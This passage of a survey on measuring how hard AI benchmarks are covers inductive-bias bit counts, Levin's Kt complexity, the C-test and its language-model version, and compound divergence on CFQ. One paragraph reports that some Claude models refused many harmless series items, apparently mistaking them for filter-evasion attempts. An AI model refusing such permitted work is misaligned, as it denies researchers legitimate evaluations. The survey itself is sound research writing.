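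Omniglot did contain harder tasks. Its creators wanted a single system that could classify characters and also draw new examples of a character, break a drawing into strokes and invent characters that fit an alphabet. By 2019, Lake and colleagues saw much less progress on these harder tasks, and no new system had attempted all of them together. They noted that many researchers had switched to an easier version of the classification task, with characters from different alphabets. One standard network had an error rate of 13.7% on the original version and 4.0% on the easier one, for which it also had more training characters.

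### Few examples, noise and combined tasks

A few-shot test is supposed to show whether a system can learn a new class from its examples. In *Are Few-Shot Learning Benchmarks too Simple?* (2019), Huang, Larochelle and Lacoste-Julien checked this by hiding the labels of the examples, which were drawings of characters. Their method grouped the unlabelled drawings by similarity and assigned each new drawing to the nearest group. To score it, they matched the groups to the true classes in whichever way best fitted the examples. With 20 characters and five drawings of each, the method was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 98.9% for a closely related method that used the labels.

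The labels of the new characters added less than one percentage point. The system had learned during training what makes two drawings the same character, and this carried over to every new alphabet. The labels mattered much more on tests that drew training and test classes from different kinds of images. Huang and colleagues also describe a set of figures that could be grouped by shape, colour or border, which makes labels indispensable. Designers would probably gain more from changing the rule that defines the classes than from cutting the number of examples.

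Some direct evidence supports the advice to add noise. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), the source of Boopathy and colleagues' method for estimating dimensionality, describes adding random noise with a chosen number of dimensions to CIFAR-10 images. The noise raised the measured dimensionality, though by less than it should have, and the versions with higher measured dimensionality mostly needed more training data to generalise.

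Adding Gaussian noise to a benchmark's images means a system needs more data to learn the same thing, but it doesn't require better generalisation. The correct label doesn't depend on the noise, so the system only has to learn to ignore it, like the irrelevant fourth digit in the earlier toy task. Developers who know about the noise can add similar noise to their training data or clean up the inputs first, and the same remedy will work on the next noisy benchmark. If the noise is strong enough to hide the object, every system fails, however well it generalises.

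Noisy Cartpole is a better case because the noise changes the method the agent needs. The agent can no longer choose its action from one reading and has to combine several over time. But engineers have had standard filters for this kind of problem for decades, so even here a high rating doesn't necessarily mean the task requires a new method.

Combined tasks show the problem most clearly. Boopathy and colleagues calculated bounds of 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁶¹ bits for a task in which a system must label an SVHN picture and a CIFAR-10 picture together, far above their figures for ImageNet. Yet anyone who has a classifier for each dataset can solve the combined task by running both. Boopathy and colleagues explain that the bits encode the knowledge that the two halves are separate, and suggest that neural networks may supply so much bias because they break inputs into smaller parts. This explanation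 is reasonable, but a designer who chose tasks by this measure would combine solved tasks and get a benchmark no harder than its parts.

### The 2024 follow-up

In the follow-up, Boopathy and colleagues applied their sampling method to four tasks, using the two spaces described earlier. They drew 100,000 smooth functions, each combining a function fitted to the training data with random variation that should vanish at the training points. They also trained 100 neural networks with nine hidden layers of 512 units, changing the starting weights and the order of the training examples each time.

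| Task | 2023 bound (bits) | Smooth functions (bits) | Neural networks (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot | 1.8 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The four tasks stayed in the same order, which Boopathy and colleagues take as confirmation that tasks with more dimensions need more bias, but the gaps between them changed greatly. Omniglot needs only 7% more bits than CIFAR-10 among smooth functions and about six times as many among networks, whereas the old bounds differed by a factor of more than 10¹¹². The new Omniglot task was also easier, with five characters from five different alphabets. The study includes no value for ImageNet, so the most surprising comparison from 2023 remains unchecked.

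The network column is more useful to designers. Networks of this kind do fairly well on MNIST without further help but not on Omniglot. Boopathy and colleagues explain that a plain network lacks the analogical structure of a few-shot task, in which the new drawing should relate to its label as the examples relate to theirs. This suggests looking for tasks whose structure common architectures don't share, not just tasks with more dimensions. The Omniglot figure is even less reliable than the MNIST one, because it is an extrapolation from 100 networks to a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁸⁰.

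A complexity measure tied to one kind of model can identify some tasks that will be too hard for that model without showing that the others will be easy. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) derives a limit on the complexity of the algorithms that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can learn. In experiments, transformers failed on a grammar task above the limit, as predicted. They also failed to master two problems below it, finding the shortest path through a network and finding the maximum flow.

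### Do harder tasks draw more out of better models?

Boopathy and colleagues want harder tasks because they expect such tasks to encourage better architectures. As evidence, they enter an existing model's test error into their formula as the target error, and treat the result as the amount of inductive bias the model supplies.

| | Linear model (bits) | ViT-H/14 (bits) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
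| CIFAR-10 | 2.250 × 10³² | 3.513 × 10³² | 1.3 × 10³² (56%) |
| ImageNet | 2.063 × 10⁴¹ | 2.461 × 10⁴¹ | 4.0 × 10⁴⁰ (19%) |

ViT-H/14 is a large vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. The conclusion that more complex tasks extract more of a model's inductive bias is based on the larger absolute increase on ImageNet. But in proportion to the total, the increase is about three times larger on CIFAR-10.

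The absolute comparison follows almost automatically from the formula. Halving the error adds one bit for every coefficient that the training data leave free, and ImageNet has roughly a billion times as many of these coefficients as CIFAR-10. Cutting ImageNet errors from 12% to 11.9% would add more bits than going from a linear model to ViT-H/14 on CIFAR-10. The table therefore can't show that ImageNet did more to separate good architectures from bad ones.

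Under the 2024 method, DenseNet, an image network from 2017, gets 507.1 bits on SVHN and 7.2 on CIFAR-10, although the 2023 estimate rates SVHN as the easier task. Several models get zero bits because the randomly sampled networks already did at least as well. These figures are rough too, partly because Boopathy and colleagues had to convert published accuracies into squared errors by treating the two as equivalent.

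Comparing biases across models is also hard with other methods. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly used measures based on a model's sensitivity to its inputs to compare models on different tasks, and that comparing large models on the same task is still difficult.

More recent work on language models suggests difficulty may not be what improves generalisation. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) examines models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Those trained only on problems with many valid answers settled into a poor reasoning strategy. Adding problems with exactly one valid answer fixed this and improved results on unfamiliar tasks. The training scores didn't support the explanation that the mixture was simply harder throughout. Trying one candidate after another rarely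 works when only one input in a vast range is correct, so the added problems rewarded a different strategy. On this evidence, a designer should ask which shortcuts a task rules out, which a count of bits doesn't show.

### Pretrained models

Another problem with the ViT-H/14 figures is that the model had learned from 303 million labelled images in a private Google collection before training on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The formula counts only the images in the benchmark's own training set, so everything the model learned from the Google images appears as inductive bias.

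Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a smaller vision transformer classified 85.30% of ImageNet pictures correctly after pretraining on 14 million images and 87.76% after pretraining on 303 million. By the reverse formula, the second version supplies more bias, although the architecture is the same. Vision transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks, and did worse than comparable ones when trained only on ImageNet. Dosovitskiy and colleagues summarise their result as "large scale training trumps inductive bias", which is close to the opposite of what the bit counts seem to show.

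For large language models the problem is much worse. To apply the measure, a designer has to know how many examples the system trained on, how far apart they are and how far they are from the test. Developers of the leading models don't publish their training data. Even with a full copy, it would be unclear what to count as an example, because a web page that explains long division isn't an example of a task in the same way as a labelled photograph.

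One option is to count only the examples in the prompt as training data and treat everything learned in pretraining as inductive bias. This fits a definition of inductive bias that includes any constraint on the learner. But a benchmark would then get the same difficulty rating whether its answers were new to the model or appeared throughout its training data, which is the distinction a test of generalisation most needs to make.

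The 2024 method could in principle include pretraining, because the user can choose any distribution of models. But this would require pretraining many language models from different starting points, which takes far too much compute at the scale of current systems. Fine-tuning one pretrained model many times with different random settings would take less compute. However, it would measure difficulty only for that model and its fine-tuned variants, while the original aim was a rating that doesn't depend on the model.

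*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) proposes a difficulty score that measures novelty directly, as a weighted sum of the numbers of new elements, operations and combinations of operations in a task. This is closer to what a designer of language model tests wants to know, and it doesn't require an enormous space of functions. It still requires a record of the model's training data. Researchers have one when they train a small model on data they generated themselves, but for a commercial model only the developer could compile it.

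## Measuring difficulty by program length and search time

Some puzzles ask the test taker to find a hidden rule, such as the one behind 2, 4, 8, 16. A designer who knows the rule can estimate how hard it is to find without a record of what the test taker has learned. One candidate measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program length that Chollet's formula uses, but it ignores how long the program takes to run. The computer scientist Leonid Levin's measure, known as Kt complexity, counts both length and running time:

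Kt(s) = the smallest value of (length of p + log₂ of p's running time), over all programs p that output s

Suppose one program for a series is 20 bits long and runs for 2³⁰ steps, while another is 30 bits long and runs for 2⁵ steps. The Kolmogorov complexity is 20, the length of the shorter program. Kt adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the length, so it is 35, because the faster program's total of 30 + 5 = 35 is less than the shorter program's 20 + 30 = 50.

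### Universal search

Kt adds these two quantities because together they determine how long it takes to find a program by trial. A searcher can't run all programs one at a time in order of length, because some never stop. Levin's universal search avoids this by working in rounds. In round k, it runs every program of length l for 2^(k − l) steps and checks whether any has printed the series. Short programs get more time than long ones, and every program gets twice as much time in each new round. With a suitable coding of programs, round k takes at most 2ᵏ steps in total.

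A 10-bit program that needs 64 steps finishes in round 16, when programs of its length get 2⁶ steps each. All the rounds through round 16 take fewer than 2¹⁷ steps in total, which is twice 2¹⁰ × 64. In general, universal search takes at most about 2^length × running time, and the logarithm of this product is Kt. Adding one bit to the program or doubling its running time doubles the search time. Hernández-Orallo extends the idea to any task by defining difficulty as the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find an acceptable solution, including steps spent trying and checking candidates.

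Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable. A program that simply lists the series always exists, and only finitely many programs have a smaller sum of length and log time. Kt can therefore be found by running each of them up to its time limit and keeping the best.

### The C-test

In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt to build the C-test, in which people continue a series of letters, as in some IQ tests. Programs in a very small language generate the series. The designers enumerated programs to look for the simplest one that generates each series, and used that program's Kt as the difficulty.

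Any finite series fits many rules, so they also required each item to be unquestionable, meaning that no rule of similar length continues the series differently. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) illustrates this with two series. The series a, b, c, a is acceptable, because every short rule that fits it gives b next. The series a, b, b, c, c is not, because two short rules fit it:

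- "The nth letter n times" produces a, b, b, c, c, c, so the next letter is c.
- "One a, then each letter twice" produces a, b, b, c, c, d, so the next letter is d.

The rules are about equally long, so neither answer is clearly better. Showing a sixth letter, c, would eliminate the rule about pairs, but the designer would then have to look for new competing rules.

The rule "print a, b, b, c, c and then z" also fits. A rule of this kind lists every letter, so it gets longer as the series does, while the length of a general rule hardly changes. With enough letters, the general rule becomes much shorter than the list. An item can be unquestionable only if its rule compresses the series in this way.

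A test taker's score is the sum, over all difficulty levels h, of hᵉ multiplied by the share of correct answers at that level. With e = 0, every level counts equally. With e = 1, full marks at level 8 count twice as much as full marks at level 4.

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, describes the results for people as preliminary. Success fell as difficulty rose and was very low from about level 8 onwards, so the measure predicted failure from the rules alone. People's scores also correlated with their IQ results. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, considered the C-test the only formal definition of intelligence that had so far produced a usable test.

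Like Kolmogorov complexity, however, Kt can shift by up to a constant when the programming language changes. Legg and Hutter note that even this limit holds only if the machines can simulate each other in linear time. Some series in the test have difficulties of 9, 12 and 14, so a shift of a few units would matter.

### IQ tests and a 960-line program

A correlation with IQ helps validate a test for people but not for machines. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a Perl program of about 960 lines that averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of 100. The program searches each question for keywords such as "next" and "sequence" to identify its type. For a number series, it checks a few common patterns, including arithmetic and geometric progressions and the Fibonacci series, and calculates the next term from whichever one fits.

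Sanghi and Dowe helped the program by rewriting most questions into a format it could read. For questions they could not enter, such as picture puzzles, they gave it the average mark for guessing, which is 1/n for a question with n options. The program could not yet handle several common question types, including number matrices and odd-one-out questions. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5 and were lowest on tests that relied on language and general knowledge.

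Even so, the result shows that series questions are a poor test of generalisation if they come from a short list of familiar patterns. Sanghi and Dowe had studied IQ tests and written the patterns into the program, so they did the generalising rather than the program. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests rely on the assumption that the test taker isn't a collection of algorithms for IQ questions, which is true of people but may not be of a computer.

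In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed that experts write a unique set of intelligence tests for a computer, and doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that the challenge had already been taken up with Sanghi and Dowe's 2003 program, which they called elementary. But a unique set of questions would have defeated that program, since Sanghi and Dowe expected it to fail any test that departed from the usual formats.

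The C-test takes its rules from a general programming language, so a short list of patterns won't cover them. But because the designers found the rules by enumerating programs, a computer can solve every item, including the hardest they could rate, by repeating the enumeration in the same language.

### A language model as the machine

C-test ONE, which Hernández-Orallo published in 2026, avoids this limit by starting from a known rule instead of searching for one. It also replaces the small programming language with a language model. A program is now an instruction in English, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", and the model runs it by writing until it has given its answer. In the original C-test, the program would have had to contain the names of the countries.

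Each token adds −log₂ p to a program's length, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the token given everything before it. A token that is almost certain therefore adds almost nothing. Simply counting tokens would be misleading, because some are much easier to predict than others. The running time is the number of tokens the model writes, including its reasoning.

The difficulty of an item also depends on what the test taker can already see:

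Kt(next terms | shown terms) = the smallest value of (−log₂ P(p | shown terms) + log₂ of the tokens used)

Here p is any description that lets the model continue the series correctly. It needs to supply only what the shown terms leave out. If a model can continue 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 without a description, the first part of the sum is zero.

### How an item enters the test

Hernández-Orallo used Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast, cheap commercial model, to write and check the rules. Three small open models each served as the reference model, which supplies the probabilities and running times. The largest, Qwen3-14B, has 14 billion parameters.

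In the generation stage, Gemini writes a rule about a given theme. The request specifies how many lists the rule should draw on (retrievals) and how many operations it should perform (transformations). For the theme of Michelin stars, Gemini proposed a rule that alternates between star tiers, basic tastes and days of the week, so the series begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday".

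To validate the rule, Gemini runs it three times without access to its earlier work, and at least two runs must produce the same series. The whole check must then give the same result when repeated.

Next, Gemini writes alternative statements of the rule, as well as rival rules that fit the opening terms but then diverge. The software adds some mechanical rivals, such as repeating the shown terms. The shortest statement of the tastes rule took 131.5 bits to encode under Qwen3-14B. A rival blocks the item if it takes at most 20.6 bits more, the length of the shortest clause that adds an exception to a rule. With five terms shown, the repeating rival took 138.9 bits, so the item was still blocked. With 13 terms shown, the shortest rival took 165.0 bits and the item passed.

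For certification, Qwen3-14B must continue the series with the help of a description. It was given the 13 terms, which include only four tastes, and had to produce the next 20. Without a description, it returned to "sweet" after the fourth taste. It made the same mistake with the description "basic tastes" (30.8 bits). With "5 basic tastes" (31.6 bits), it added umami and got all 20 terms right, using 1,184 tokens. The item's Kt is therefore 31.6 + log₂ 1,184 = 41.8 bits. An item is not certified if the reference model can continue it only from a list of the answers.

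Finally, twelve language models took the test. Each was given the 13 terms and had three attempts to predict the next five, all of which had to be right. The models succeeded in 14 of 36 attempts, and the most common wrong answer again returned to "sweet" after four tastes.

This item shows a weakness in the check for rivals. Gemini, which ran the rules, lists five basic tastes, but Qwen3-14B continued the same series with four when its description said only "basic tastes". If Qwen3-14B had run the rules, similar wording might have counted as a rival. The 13 terms don't settle whether there is a fifth taste, so the item is unquestionable only for someone who accepts Gemini's list. Hernández-Orallo mentions another certified item whose opening terms can be read more simply as a nursery rhyme, a reading that the search for rivals missed.

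### How well Kt predicted failure

Gemini produced 151 items, of which 107 were valid. Under Qwen3-14B, 71 of these were unquestionable and 51 received a certificate. The table compares the three reference models. It gives each measure's rank correlation with the twelve models' average success, so a value near −1 means success falls steadily as the measure rises.

| Reference model | Unquestionable items | Certified items | Correlation of Kt with success (95% interval) | Correlation of the original rule's length in characters |
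|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71 | 51 | −0.79 (−0.87 to −0.67) | −0.68 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 80 | 38 | −0.72 (−0.88 to −0.48) | −0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 32 | −0.53 (−0.75 to −0.19) | −0.41 |

With Qwen3-14B, success also fell from each difficulty band to the next.

| Kt (bits) | Items | Success of all twelve models | Success of the six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
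| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

These are good results for a measure that uses none of the twelve models' answers, but part of the correlation comes from simply separating very easy items from the rest. Qwen3-14B continued 15 of the 51 items without any description, and all 15 have very low Kt values. Unsurprisingly, other models, most of them stronger, also did well on these items, with an average success of 86%.

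Running time added almost nothing to the correlation, which was −0.78 for description length alone and −0.79 for Kt. Hernández-Orallo explains that the logarithm of running time grows slowly, so even a million tokens would add only 20 bits, but he expects running time to matter more in longer tasks. So far, the evidence supports measuring the missing information in bits but doesn't show that search time needs to be part of the measure.

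Kt can rank items without realistically estimating how much computation a solver needs. One item begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. Each term is the first three letters of a month's name spelled backwards, followed by the term's position in the series. The item's Kt of 50.3 bits corresponds to a blind search of about 10¹⁵ steps, but the six strongest models solved it on every attempt with budgets of at most 16,000 tokens. They evidently don't try descriptions in the order that universal search would.

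### What made items harder

Items became harder with more transformations, but hardly any harder with more lists to recall. The requested number of transformations had a correlation of −0.60 with success, compared with −0.16 for retrievals. Among the strongest models, the number of retrievals made practically no difference.

How much the shown terms reveal about the rule also mattered. A ratio like the one in Chollet's formula divides the number of bits needed to describe the rule given the shown terms by the number needed without them. This ratio had a correlation of −0.61 with success, so the missing information in bits was the better predictor. Still, models succeeded only 22% of the time on the 16 items where the shown terms shortened the description by less than a tenth.

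One such item names the snooker balls in order of their point values and attaches a number to each. The rule for term n multiplies n by the ball's value, squares the result, adds up the digits of the square, adds n, reverses the digits and halves the answer if it is even. The fourth term is therefore "brown 71". Sixty terms reduced the number of bits needed to state this rule only from 303 to 290. Nearly all the models continued the colours correctly, but none found the numbers.

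The models failed to find a new rule here, which is closer to a failure of generalisation than a slip in a long multiplication is. But the rule is an arbitrary string of operations, so failing to guess it may be weak evidence of whether machines can discover the rules people want them to find. A designer who only maximised Kt would probably produce puzzles that resemble ciphers.

Real ciphers would cause the opposite error, because the measure would understate their difficulty. A rule that applies a standard cryptographic function can be short, but the terms it produces look random. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that such an item would have a low Kt even though nobody could solve it. The test contains no such items because the reference model can't run code or compute the function itself. A reference model able to run code could certify them.

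### Can a weak examiner grade stronger models?

Hernández-Orallo's main claim is that a weak examiner can produce and grade items that no current system can solve. The idea is plausible because following a rule is much easier than discovering it. Qwen3-14B produced the next 12 terms correctly when given the snooker rule, while far stronger models that saw only the series failed. Five of the ten items above 190 bits received no correct answer from any model.

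Only part of the examiner was weak. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the rules, ran them and proposed most of the rivals. When it took the test itself, it succeeded on 54% of attempts at the 71 unquestionable items, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest model tested. The experiment shows that an examiner can set items it can't solve, but not that a much weaker model could have written them.

For each model, Hernández-Orallo fitted a logistic curve in which the predicted success rate falls from 1 towards 0 as Kt increases. The region beyond current models runs from 190 bits to 380 bits, the Kt of the hardest certified item. In this region, even GPT-5.6-sol is predicted to succeed less than a third of the time. The fit includes artificial data points that assume perfect success at zero bits, but removing them only moves the start of the region to 197 bits. The models' positions on the scale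 agree fairly well with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

The small number of items is a bigger problem. On the ten items above 190 bits, GPT-5.6-sol was correct in 27% of its attempts and solved two of the items on most attempts. The 95% interval for that two-in-ten share runs from 3% to 56%, so the true share could be well above one third. Only three of the ten items are above 255 bits, and the upper limit of 380 bits comes from a single item.

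Success also doesn't follow Kt closely within this region. The 380-bit item received one correct answer in 36 attempts, while the 192-bit item received none. Two items at 237 and 242 bits were fairly easy for the six strongest models, which succeeded on 78% and 61% of attempts. These items have high Kt values because their descriptions spell out lists, such as the colours of the rainbow, that stronger models can supply themselves. Every Kt estimate is an upper bound, and further searching had already lowered the estimates for these two items. The test can identify a group of very hard items, but there is no good evidence yet that it can rank them by difficulty.

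Some failures may have had little to do with difficulty. The original versions of three Claude models refused at least one attempt on 22 of the 51 certified items, including eight of the ten hardest. Hernández-Orallo suspects that the series triggered the safety filters because they resembled attempts to get around them. He therefore used versions that pass a refused request to another model, so some scores reflect more than one system. Excluding these models' remaining non-answers did not change the correlation of −0.79.

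An item's measured difficulty depends heavily on the reference model. The series of reversed months has a Kt of 50.3 bits under Qwen3-14B, which needed only the hint "Month names reversed", but 113.5 bits under Qwen3-8B and 127.7 under Phi-4-reasoning, which both needed the full rule. The ranking of the twelve models is much more stable, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between reference models. But only Qwen3-14B certified any of the ten hardest items, so nobody has checked the top of the scale with another reference model.

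The test also contains only series, which are in English and have mostly Western content. Legg and Hutter had already criticised the original C-test for being static, since success in the world also depends on choosing actions that affect what happens next. Hernández-Orallo proposes small games as a next step. The designer would then have to measure the length of the solution rather than the game's program, because a complicated game can have a simple winning strategy. This problem doesn't arise in a series puzzle, where the rule is both the task and the solution.

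### SuperARC

SuperARC, which Alberto Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues published in 2026, also orders series by algorithmic complexity, but most of its series are binary. According to Hernández-Orallo, SuperARC equates compression with comprehension and treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination. Its main finding is that language models asked for the pattern behind a series mostly return the equivalent of "print the sequence".

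Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC has a fixed set of series and doesn't check for rival continuations. He also finds its main result unsurprising, since language models can't use their usual knowledge on binary strings. The objection about rivals is strong, because a model can lose marks for a reasonable answer. The case against binary strings is weaker, because it makes sense to remove anything a system could have memorised from a test meant to measure how well it finds new rules. The tastes item in C-test ONE shows the problem with keeping such knowledge, since the models' answers depended largely on whether they counted umami.

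## Controlling the distance between training and test data

A designer can also make a test harder without changing its items, by choosing which items a system trains on. If the training set contains "walk twice" and "jump left", then "jump twice" tests whether the system can handle a new combination of familiar parts, an ability researchers call compositional generalisation. If the training set also contains "jump twice", that item only tests memory.

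Researchers used to build tests of generalisation by rule of thumb, for example by training on short items and testing on long ones. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced compound divergence, a number that measures how differently the training and test sets combine the same parts.

### Atoms and compounds

The method works on datasets that a program generates from a list of rules, because the program can record which rules produced each example. The rules are called atoms, and combinations of them are called compounds. The atoms of "Who directed Inception?" include the verb "direct", the name "Inception" and the pattern "Who [verb] [name]?". If the training set contains this question and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", it contains every atom of "Who produced Inception?" but not that combination of them.

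To compare the two sets, one works out the share of each atom or compound in the training set (p) and in the test set (q). The Chernoff coefficient combines these shares:

C_α = sum of p^α × q^(1−α) over all atoms or compounds

It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The divergences are

atom divergence = 1 − C_0.5

compound divergence = 1 − C_0.1

Setting α to 0.5 treats the training and test sets alike, so atoms have to be about equally common in both. Setting it to 0.1 makes the divergence depend mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. If a single compound makes up the whole test set but only 1% of the training set, the compound divergence is 1 − 0.01^0.1, or 0.37. With an α of 0.5, it would be 0.9.

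Small compounds are often part of larger ones. Keysers and colleagues therefore give little weight to a compound that nearly always appears within the same larger compound, to avoid counting one combination twice.

### Four commands and two splits

Take four commands that use the same five words:

1. walk twice and jump left
2. jump left and walk twice
3. walk left and jump twice
4. jump twice and walk left

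To keep the arithmetic short, only pairs of a verb and its modifier count as compounds here, although the full method also counts larger combinations.

| | Training | Test | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Split B | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 |

Every command contains each word once, so the atoms are equally common in training and test under both splits. In Split A, each of the four pairs makes up a quarter of both sets. The coefficient is 4 × 0.25^0.1 × 0.25^0.9 = 1, so the divergence is 0. In Split B, "walk twice" and "jump left" occur only in training, while "walk left" and "jump twice" occur only in the test. Every term in the sum is zero, so the divergence is 1.

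Training on walking and testing on jumping would also give a compound divergence of 1, but a system might fail only because the word "jump" was missing from its training data. The atom divergence therefore has to stay low. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its levels of difficulty, between splits that leave some values of a factor out of training and splits that include every value but leave out some combinations.

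The training commands in Split B are consistent with "walk" meaning "walk two times" and "twice" meaning nothing. A learner that adopted this reading would get the test wrong, even though the reading fits the training data. Maximum divergence alone doesn't rule out such readings, but a larger training set in which each word appears in many combinations makes them less likely.

### The CFQ experiment

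Keysers and colleagues build their splits with a greedy algorithm that starts with empty training and test sets and adds examples to each in turn. At every step it picks the example that keeps both divergences closest to their targets, and it sometimes removes an example so that it can undo an early choice. For a maximum compound divergence (MCD) split, the algorithm seeks the highest compound divergence it can reach with an atom divergence of at most 0.02. Because the algorithm makes some random choices, repeated runs produce different splits.

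They applied this to CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), a set of 239,357 English questions that they generated from 443 rules. One example is "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", where M3 stands for a name. The system has to translate each question into a database query. Each split had about 96,000 training questions and 12,000 test questions.

Older ways of splitting the data changed the combinations very little. Excluding every test query pattern from the training set gave a compound divergence of 0.008, and testing on longer queries gave 0.176. The three MCD splits reached 0.69 to 0.71.

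Three neural networks trained from scratch did almost perfectly on random splits and very badly on MCD splits. The results were similar on SCAN, an older and simpler dataset of commands such as "turn left twice and jump".

| Architecture | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
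| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

The most common error on CFQ was leaving out part of the query, such as the condition for an adjective. Keysers and colleagues tuned the networks' settings on a random split, because tuning them on data that resembled the test would have leaked information about which combinations the test contained.

Across splits with intermediate compound divergences, in steps of 0.1, average accuracy fell as divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, compared with 11% to 22% for the ratio of training length to test length. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that the relation also holds for architectures designed for compositional generalisation.

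Few other measures of difficulty have predicted failure this well. But the split by query length was harder than expected from its divergence, so length also adds some difficulty. MCD splits with nearly the same divergence can also differ a lot in difficulty. T5-base, a small pretrained language model, later scored 58.5%, 27.0% and 18.4% on CFQ's three MCD splits, whose divergences are 0.694, 0.713 and 0.704. A designer can use the measure to make a split much harder, but not to compare the difficulty of splits with similar divergences.

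### Divergence without difficulty

A test can even get easier as divergence rises. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) kept a SCAN test fixed and varied only the training data. In one task, small transformers had to use "jump" in long commands after seeing it only on its own. They nearly always failed when the training data contained just the three other original verbs. Adding 90 invented verbs, while keeping the training set about the same size, raised accuracy to 93%. Compound divergence also rose, and its correlation with accuracy across 24 training sets was +0.94.

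This can happen because the invented verbs add combinations that the test doesn't contain, so the combinations both sets share make up less of the training data. If their share falls to a tenth, the coefficient in the formula is multiplied by 0.1^0.1, or 0.79, and a divergence of 0 becomes 0.21. Meanwhile, the learner has seen many more words used as verbs, which makes it easier to treat "jump" as one.

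The same happened with sentence structure. In COGS, a dataset for translating sentences into logical formulas, phrases like "a cat on a mat" appear only as objects in training but as subjects in one of the tests. Adding other kinds of noun phrase to the training data raised accuracy on that test from 1.7% to 92.4%.

Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is too vague to serve as a general method. Their results show that one can't use it to compare training sets that differ in variety, but they don't overturn the CFQ experiment, in which every split drew on the same pool of questions and the same rules. To make a test harder, a designer should withhold combinations that the test requires from the training data, since adding irrelevant ones raises compound divergence but may help the learner.

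A new combination can also have the same effect as one in the training set. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters. They showed some models only the final output of each sequence. When the functions were random one-to-one substitutions of letters, these models scored 0% on unseen sequences, even those with just two functions. When the researchers padded the sequences with a function that does nothing, accuracy was nearly perfect. With this padding, many "unseen" sequences differed from a training sequence only in where the do-nothing function appeared, so they had exactly the same effect.

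Different sequences of ordinary functions, such as sorting or keeping only the vowels, often give the same output by chance. Pruthi and colleagues grouped sequences whose outputs matched on at least 1% of inputs. Accuracy was 4% when no group appeared in both training and test, and 70% when every test sequence shared a group with a training sequence. When they grouped only sequences that matched on at least 95% of inputs, accuracy with no shared groups was 84%, because some test sequences still matched training sequences on a smaller share of inputs. They therefore want designers to call a combination unseen only if its mapping from inputs to outputs is new.

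Models that also saw the intermediate outputs did well on new sequences of the same length, including the substitutions. They had trouble when functions appeared in unfamiliar positions, and accuracy fell steadily as the test distribution of functions over positions moved further from the training distribution. A low atom divergence doesn't prevent this drop, because atom divergence depends on how often a part appears, not on where it appears.

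### How systems overcame the CFQ splits

Accuracy on the MCD splits rose from below 20% to 95% in about three years. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, compare their own method with earlier ones:

| System | Average accuracy on the three MCD splits |
|---|---|
| T5-base | 34.6% |
| T5-3B, a larger version | 49.5% |
| T5-3B with an intermediate form of the query | 83.9% |
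| LeAR, an architecture for learning grammars | 90.9% |
| Dynamic least-to-most prompting | 95.0% |

Part of the difficulty came from the format of the answer. In the third row, training the same model to produce an intermediate form of the query added 34 points, although the split and its divergence stayed the same.

Drozdov and colleagues prompted Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on code, instead of training a model themselves. The model first breaks a question into its grammatical parts. A search then picks 4 to 35 worked examples from a pool of 1,000 training questions, covering as many of those parts as possible. Finally, the model translates a series of simpler questions, each with the earlier answers in view, until it reaches the full one. For a question about what an art director produced, it might begin with "What was directed by M3". Each step adds only a little to the last,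 so the model never has to go from the training examples to the full test question at once.

But much of the gain came from the model itself. On 500 questions from the first MCD split, Codex scored 80.8% with ordinary worked examples and no decomposition, compared with 94.4% for the full method. T5-3B had scored 65.0% on that split after training on all 96,000 questions.

### What pretraining does to a split

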